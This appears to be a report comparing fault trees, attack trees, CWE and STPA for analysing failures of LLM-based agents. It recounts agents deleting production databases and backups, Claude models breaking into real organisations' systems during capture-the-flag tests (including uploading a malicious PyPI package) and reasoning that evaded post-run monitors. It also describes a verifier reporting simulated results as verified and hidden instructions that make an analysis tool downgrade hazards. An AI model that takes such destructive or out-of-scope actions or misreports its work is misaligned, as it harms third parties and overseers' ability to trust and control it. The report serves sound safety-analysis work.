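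Replit responded by separating development from production. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, which would make the access event in the fault tree false. But the documentation also describes an indirect route: when a user publishes an application, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, also take effect in production. A fault tree for the current product would need a branch for this route, with events for the user's decision to publish and for the failure of any check at that point.

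We can learn more about backups from two later deletions. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data courses, along with its automated snapshots. The operator, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent had used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, with an outdated record of what existed. In April 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS found an access key with excessive rights in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups.

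In a fault tree for permanent loss, "the database is gone" and "the backup is gone" would normally sit under an AND gate. An analyst who treated them as independent would have judged the loss very unlikely, but in both cases one action destroyed the database and its backup together, which is a common cause failure. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three incidents the data was saved by a layer that the agent could not reach. At DataTalks.Club, that layer was a snapshot that Amazon's support team held internally.

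The model flaw is also harder to name in the DataTalks.Club case. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev had also wanted a second website to share the site's infrastructure, and the model, Claude, had advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. A CWE label for the agent's rights would leave out both human decisions, but an STPA control structure that included the operator could represent them.

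### Tests that reached the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests.

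Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth and examined the first three in depth.

The most worrying incident for Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

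In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. The September assessment withdrew that judgement. When researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5, the instances labelled 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

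Anthropic names two model flaws, biased reasoning (the models explained away evidence) and recklessness (they pursued the task even when this could cause harm). The downstream flaw is the open connection. The missing checks are a test of the network's isolation before each run and live monitoring of the logs. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope.

A fault tree would put the open connection and the model's harmful action under an AND gate. That would be correct, but the two events are closely related, so the analyst needs the probability of a harmful action given that the network is open. A test in a properly sealed network cannot show how a model treats evidence that its environment is real, because everything there is in fact simulated. Anthropic had never run a test that had both mixed signals about whether the environment was simulated and no solution within its scope.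 In one it built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%, although this test was itself a simulation.

The tree also needs a common cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain instead of four independent model failures, because one partner built all the tests. The shared partner explains why every model could reach the internet, but not why one of them stopped and the others carried on.

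Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A tree that showed failures of the model and of the after-run monitors as independent events would therefore underestimate the chance that both fail.

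An attack tree for the exercise would have the fictional company's secret at its root and would not include outside organisations. The analyst would need a second tree, with compromising an outside organisation as the goal and the model as the threat source. MATRA's category for accidents fits this case poorly, because the models searched for alternative routes as an attacker would. An attack tree can represent that search, but it has no node for the models' mistaken view of their surroundings, which directed the search.

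CWE would cover the weak passwords and missing authentication that the models exploited. But those flaws were in the systems of victims who had no part in the tests, so listing them would not explain why a test reached those systems.

STPA fits this case best because the failure centres on a controller with a wrong process model. The control structure would also include Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which had feedback showing that the connection was open. The fourth incident also involved a missing command. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident as closely as the others.

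The usual remedy for a wrong process model is better feedback, which would have only partly worked here. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload. When they added signs that the network was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

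An STPA analyst would therefore have to consider feedback that arrives but changes nothing. STPA would not have supplied these percentages or the reason for the bias. Anthropic searched its training data for a single root cause and did not find one.

### Errors that persist

The Mythos 5 run contained plenty of evidence against the model's assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) investigated how common this is, using 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. Most of the tasks were questions that required research. Many runs were short, with a median of 9 steps in one of the two main groups.

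A separate instance of Claude read each run and completed a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, whether anything later contradicted it, and how the agents responded. Every answer about a step had to cite a place in the run. No person labelled the same runs with the same form, so nobody knows how closely a human reader would agree. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared where Claude placed the start of the error with the decisive mistake that people had already marked in 88 of the runs. The two were within one step in 52 of the 88.

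| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed runs | 95 |
| Contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent received that evidence and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

In 60 of the 68 runs with such evidence (88%), no agent acted on what it had received. In one example, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

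The sample contains only failures, so it excludes any run in which an agent noticed the evidence, corrected the error and succeeded. If agents did that in nine runs out of ten, the study would include only the tenth. The 88% is therefore not the probability that an agent ignores evidence.

A static fault tree handles errors like these poorly because it records whether an event happens, not how long its effects last. The booking tree gives the reviewer one chance to stop one query. In the agent runs, the error typically began about a fifth of the way through and reached the final output several steps later, with a chance to catch it at each step in between. An analyst can combine those chances into one basic event, "nobody corrects the error in time", but doing so hides most of what an engineer would want to know.

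Drawing the chances separately soon becomes unmanageable, because a run of 33 steps has 528 ways to pair the step where an error begins with a later step where evidence appears. The chances are also not independent, because an agent that has explained away one piece of evidence may well explain away the next.

The chance of stopping also changes during a run. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read. If the reminder had come three turns earlier, it stopped immediately in 40%. A single probability for "the model ignores the scope" couldn't be right for both situations. A sequential AND gate would not help, because it records the order of events but not the time between them.

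Noticing an error is also different from removing it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses removed the error completely, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A tree should therefore have two branches here:

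```
The error is still in place at the end of the run
OR
├─ Nobody notices it
└─ Somebody notices it, but the response leaves it in place
```

Restoring the agents to an earlier state would not have been enough in most cases. The annotations suggest it would have worked in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with such a judge, so these figures are estimates of what might have helped.

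In the experiment with isolated tool outputs, the instances that labelled 79% of the outputs as likely to be real ran on the same model that had explained the evidence away, but they had read different material beforehand. A reviewer may therefore do better with the raw evidence than with the agent's account of it, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. It would also have to recognise a simulated system as simulated.

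STPA is better suited to persistent errors than a tree is, because a process model can stay wrong over many commands and the analyst asks what would update it. CWE describes lasting defects in software, so it doesn't cover a mistaken belief that forms during one run.

### Ordinary flaws around the model

Some of the failures in those collections had nothing to do with an agent's judgement. Wang and colleagues noticed that many runs ended with the same crash. A content filter at the model's provider blocked a request from the agent in charge, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search, which did not depend on Claude's labels, found the crash in 26 of the 58 runs of one system. The program printed such an answer in 25 of those runs, and in 21 of the 25 the human labellers blamed an agent other than the one in charge.

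An analyst who relied on those labels would assign failures of the surrounding program to the model's node in a fault tree. These failures also need a different remedy, since a better model would not stop a program from returning a made-up answer after a crash.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides a larger collection of such flaws. An MCP server is a program that gives a model access to tools or data, such as a database or a web service. The study covers faults in the servers' own code and excludes those in the models and the standard development kits.

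| Stage of selection | Number |
|---|---|
| GitHub projects with code for an MCP server | 13,555 |
| Projects left after removing unpopular or inactive ones | 470 |
| Projects left after a manual check | 279 |
| Closed issues in those projects | 9,742 |
| Issues in English | 8,304 |
| Issues that report bugs | 3,282 |
| Bug reports related to MCP, labelled by hand | 407 |

Only about 12% of the bug reports concern MCP itself, so most faults in these servers are not specific to connecting a model. Taraghi and colleagues sorted the 407 reports into five broad categories, and the practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all five occur.

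Their advice to developers includes checking that a tool's response has the expected form, testing the boundaries between components, diagnosing configuration problems and keeping log output separate. The flaws this advice addresses can turn a correct model output into a failure. For example, if a server reports success after a change has failed, the agent starts its next step from a false premise. An analyst who reads only the agent's messages may mistake this for a hallucination.

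The counts are approximate because the researchers used a language model to separate bug reports from other issues. None of the nine models they tried classified more than 77% of 40 test issues correctly, although a later step refined the results. The sample also covers only projects that use the Python development kit and have attracted some users. Like the counts of CVE records, the 407 reports cannot supply a failure rate for a tree.

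Bug reports are also a poor source for finding excessive permissions, the flaw that mattered most in the booking and Replit cases. People report software when it stops working, and excessive permissions don't stop it from working. If a server lets an agent edit every booking, its users will have nothing to report until the agent sends the wrong query.

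## Choosing, combining and reviewing the methods

No published study appears to test fault trees, attack trees, CWE and STPA on the same LLM-integrated system. The closest studies compare two or three methods on other systems. These studies include FMEA, which starts from the ways each component can fail, but none includes attack trees or CWE.

### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each method, a group had two hours of training and two hours for the task, then submitted one agreed list of software safety requirements.

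| Average per task | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row recall, which usually means the share of the real items that someone found. Here it means each method's share of what the three methods produced between them. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, as they would if a requirement found with two methods counted twice. The row therefore shows how much each method generated, with trivial and vital requirements counted equally.

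Dividing the first row by the third gives STPA the highest output per minute, at 0.38% of the total, compared with 0.35% for FMEA and 0.26% for fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless conclude that fault trees and FMEA are more efficient than STPA, because they take less time. The STPA groups were close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with longer sessions.

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but they come from nine lists, three for each method. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. They found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. The abstract reports no difference in how applicable the students found the methods, but in the detailed results they found STPA more applicable than FMEA.

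The task suited fault trees badly, and the experiment did not score minimal cut sets, which are a fault tree's main product. The result is good evidence that beginners using STPA write longer and more varied lists of requirements, but not that STPA explains a known failure better.

### One analyst for each method

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to one system, which warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. An experienced analyst had already analysed the system with STPA. An experienced colleague who had not seen those results then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents.

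STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 30 different hazards in total, 13 of them common to both methods. The number in common depends on how finely each analyst divided the hazards. Two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the 13 common FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 on the STPA list. The published list of 30 has no STPA entry for 8 hazards and no FMEA entry for 11, so an analyst who used either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the list.

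FMEA and STPA found similar kinds of hazard. FMEA found software errors about as well as STPA, although STPA's supporters have argued that older methods cannot find them. STPA gave more detailed causes, including signals that arrive too late, while FMEA ranked the risks. The analysts roughly estimated that both methods took them about the same time.

Because a different person used each method, nobody can tell which differences came from the methods and which from the people. Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably reach different results. They thought this was unlikely to have affected their own study because both analysts were experienced, but experienced analysts can still reach different results.

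They also point out that people who helped develop STPA had carried out earlier comparisons that favoured it. One study they cite covers the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned cargo spacecraft whose engineers had used fault trees to get it certified. According to the study, STPA identified every cause in the fault trees, plus others in the software and in how the parts fitted together. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods on a real system, but a test by people with no stake in either would be more convincing.

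### A comparison on an AI product

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product for professional artists. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate text-to-image models. They then used both methods on each of three parts of the product's life: preparing the training data, connecting the model to other software, and use by an artist. One person led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

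For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter that removes foreign words might also remove new English words or words that only some social groups use. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them to the product team too late. The FMEA covered six filtering steps but not communication between the teams.

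The second part of the analysis is the closest to an LLM-integrated system. One filter checks the user's text, the model generates images, and another filter checks the images. FMEA produced 14 failure modes for this part, and STPA produced 16 unsafe control actions. But the product only displays a picture and has nothing like a database that executes the model's output, so the comparison does not show which method would find excessive write access more reliably.

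Rismani and colleagues describe their lists as illustrations and warn that results can differ drastically with the chosen scope, so the similar totals mean little. The same person also led both kinds of analysis, and ideas from one could easily have carried over into the other.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version, DeepSTPA, on an automatic emergency brake. DeepSTPA also covers data collection, model training and the functions of individual layers inside the model. It may help someone who has already chosen STPA and can inspect the model, but the paper does not compare STPA with a different kind of method.

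### Reasons for choosing a method

With so little comparative evidence, researchers justify their choice of method mostly by argument. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study coding agents inside an AI company and the danger that people gradually lose control of them. They set fault trees aside because they think the method traces harm to the failure of individual parts and so misses dangers that arise from interactions. They also object that fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

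They also reject calculating probabilities for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of models' tendency to misbehave are still immature. They note that analysts of cyber misuse, by contrast, have a standard catalogue of attack techniques and decades of threat data.

Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA and two related methods. They use System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to look for gaps in a system's planned controls, which they take from published safety frameworks, and FRAM to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can build up into a hazard.

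Their reasons are strong for a slow loss of oversight but weaker for the booking database, where the trigger is clear and a team can measure how often it occurs. A fault tree can also represent an interaction once somebody has noticed it, though STPA gives more help in noticing it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives more practical reasons. STPA covers human and organisational causes as well as technical ones, and a team can begin with the losses it considers most serious. The paper cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging for the effort involved, but Google made this judgement in hindsight, and there was no comparable fault-tree analysis of the same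 service.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also want to look beyond the model, but they chose attack trees because an attack on a model may first require an attack on something else, such as the server that stores its parameters or an outside source of information. They also wanted a method that engineers could use early, with partial knowledge of the system, to decide which attack paths to deal with first. STPA would have covered the surrounding components too, but it does not rank attacks by how easy they are.

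*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises organisations that run several agents together. Its main warning is that agents that are safe separately may not be safe as a group. It recommends five tools: simulations, data from actual use, comparison with a baseline, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and tests of the models' abilities. It also advises testing in stages, so that the possible harm grows only as evidence accumulates.

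That toolkit includes none of the four methods. Reid and colleagues concentrate on observing and measuring failures, and they leave the organisation to judge how severe each failure is because that depends on what the agents do. Their techniques could show how often two agents make the same mistake, but not whether the mistake can reach a production database, which depends on the permissions and connections around the agents.

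### Matching the method to the question

The choice is easier when the analyst knows what decision the analysis has to support.

| Method | Question it answers | Inputs it needs | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes are enough to produce this outcome? | One top event and a description of the design; failure rates for a probability | Minimal cut sets and, with data, a probability | Causes and interactions that nobody thought of |
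| Attack tree | How could an adversary reach this goal, and which route is easiest? | The attacker's goal and abilities, a system diagram, known techniques | Attack paths with costs or ratings | Accidents, unless the analyst adds them |
| CWE | Which known types of defect were present, and how were they connected? | A flaw that somebody has found and can describe | Standard labels, sometimes a chain or composite | The model's own mistakes and how one system combines its parts |
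| STPA | Which commands would be dangerous, and what would allow them? | Losses, hazards and a drawing of control and feedback | Unsafe control actions, scenarios and safety requirements | How often a failure happens |

A developer deciding whether a human reviewer makes the booking agent safe enough needs a fault tree, because the decision depends on a failure rate. STPA is more useful if the developer has not yet decided what the agent may do, since its results can still change the design. An attack tree is worth the effort once outsiders can supply text that the agent reads. CWE is most useful after somebody has found a flaw and wants developers of other products to recognise it.

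### Trees that contain accidents and attacks

Researchers have already combined fault trees and attack trees, starting from how much the two have in common. Budde and colleagues show that the basic versions, in which the order of events does not matter, are mathematically equivalent.

A fault tree and an attack tree with the same structure can give different results when the analyst adds probabilities. Suppose that an outcome requires one event with a probability of 0.7 and at least one of two others, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If all three are independent accidents, the probability of the outcome is 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15) = 0.455. If they are attack steps and the attacker picks the alternative more likely to succeed, it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a single tree produces the same two results.

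Fault trees and attack trees also combine times differently. Two components in use at the same time wear out in parallel, so Budde and colleagues take the time until both have failed to be the longer of their two failure times. A lone burglar who has to switch off an alarm and quieten a dog must do one after the other, so the times add up.

A tree that covers both domains must therefore distinguish chance events from choices. Kumar and Stoelinga proposed such a tree in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017). It can combine accidental failures and deliberate steps under the same top event. The analyst can find the most likely attack path, the most costly failure or the expected impact of an attack, each within a given period or attacker's budget. The analyst can also identify the attack step that most affects the result. They designed the method for computer-controlled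 physical systems, such as power plants and medical devices, and demonstrated it in three case studies.

One number is often not enough for such a tree. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns against merging safety and security into a single measure, because the two fields measure different things. It uses a model in which an attacker's choices alternate with chance events, and finds the set of attacks that no other attack beats on every measure. For example, the set includes both an attack that costs €1,000 and works one time in ten and one that costs €5,000 and works half the time, if no other attack is both cheaper and more likely to succeed than either of them. The warning also applies to MATRA, which scores accidents and attacks in the same way.

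In another published combination, the analyst keeps the fault tree and expands some of its basic events into attack trees. The injected instruction in the booking tree is a basic event that can be expanded this way, because it represents an adversary's action.

None of the combined attack and fault trees that Budde and colleagues compared in 2021 included defences. Researchers have since added them. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) applies trees that combine attacks, faults and defences to a smart grid and an aerospace system. *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield* (Soltani et al., 2026) estimates how defences change the minimal cut sets in another case study, using approximate calculations, whereas earlier work on these trees used exact ones.

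No one appears to have published an attack-fault tree for a system built around a language model, and Budde and colleagues' comparison is mathematical, with no AI component. Experience with these combined trees is limited even outside AI. Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues (2021) noted a lack of large case studies on how safety and security affect each other, and Soltani et al. repeat the point five years later. Pekaric et al. (2026) nevertheless consider attack-fault trees a powerful tool for exploring those effects.

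An analyst who used a combined tree for the booking platform would still face the problems of the separate trees. They would still need to find a failure rate for mistakes the model makes without being attacked and a cost or success rate for the injected instruction, because combining the trees provides neither.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by checking that each serious outcome has at least one accidental cause, meaning one that requires no attacker, or a reason why there is none. Nagaraja and Bahsi put a security violation at the root of each tree, so their trees have no branch for a model that drops a condition by itself. Most of the incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* had a root cause other than injected instructions.

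Standing permissions should appear as conditions that are either true or false. Nagaraja and Bahsi score every node below the root for exploitability, which leaves no natural place for such conditions. If an analysis of a specific platform gives a permission a probability, the reviewer should ask to see the account settings. In an STPA diagram, the permission should appear as a command that the agent can send.

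Protections on separate branches may fail from the same cause. Reid and colleagues describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. The reviewer should ask what the protections have in common, such as a model, a prompt or an account that can delete both the data and its backup. If the analysis multiplies the protections' failure rates, it should cite a test that ran them on the same inputs. The fault tree should include any shared cause, and Budde and colleagues list a gate designed for common cause failures.

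Any figure for the model's behaviour should come with the model version, prompt and settings. Yang's tests showed that a new version can have a very different error rate. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is a good example of such reporting. It describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and it presents the tool's analysis of itself with the names of the two models, the temperature and the random seed. If the analysed system has changed models since the tests, the reviewer can often keep the tree but should ask for new rates.

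The last check is whether a second analyst would draw the same control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls this repeatability and notes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective. The paper did not compare the results of several analysts, but it reports that following written steps for the drawing often meant returning to the source documents to confirm details.

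Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, tested people using another method that examines a system as a whole. Individual participants performed poorly, but the results became significantly more valid when the researchers pooled them. An expert who reviewed the supposed false alarms concluded that some might be credible risks. A reviewer should therefore have the second analyst work from the same documents without seeing the first drawing, and should investigate any entry that only one analyst included before deleting it.

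Using a language model for a second analysis can be cheap, but it introduces hazards of its own. According to the self-analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, instructions hidden in a system description could make the tool suppress or downgrade hazards. Links between hazards and losses could also be broken, which would stop a reviewer from noticing gaps. A person therefore has to check that each entry leads back to a loss and that each loss has entries.

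A reviewer could quickly compare two drawings of the booking platform. If only one shows that the agent can reach the production database from the developer's workstation, the reviewer should find out which drawing is correct before reading any probabilities.
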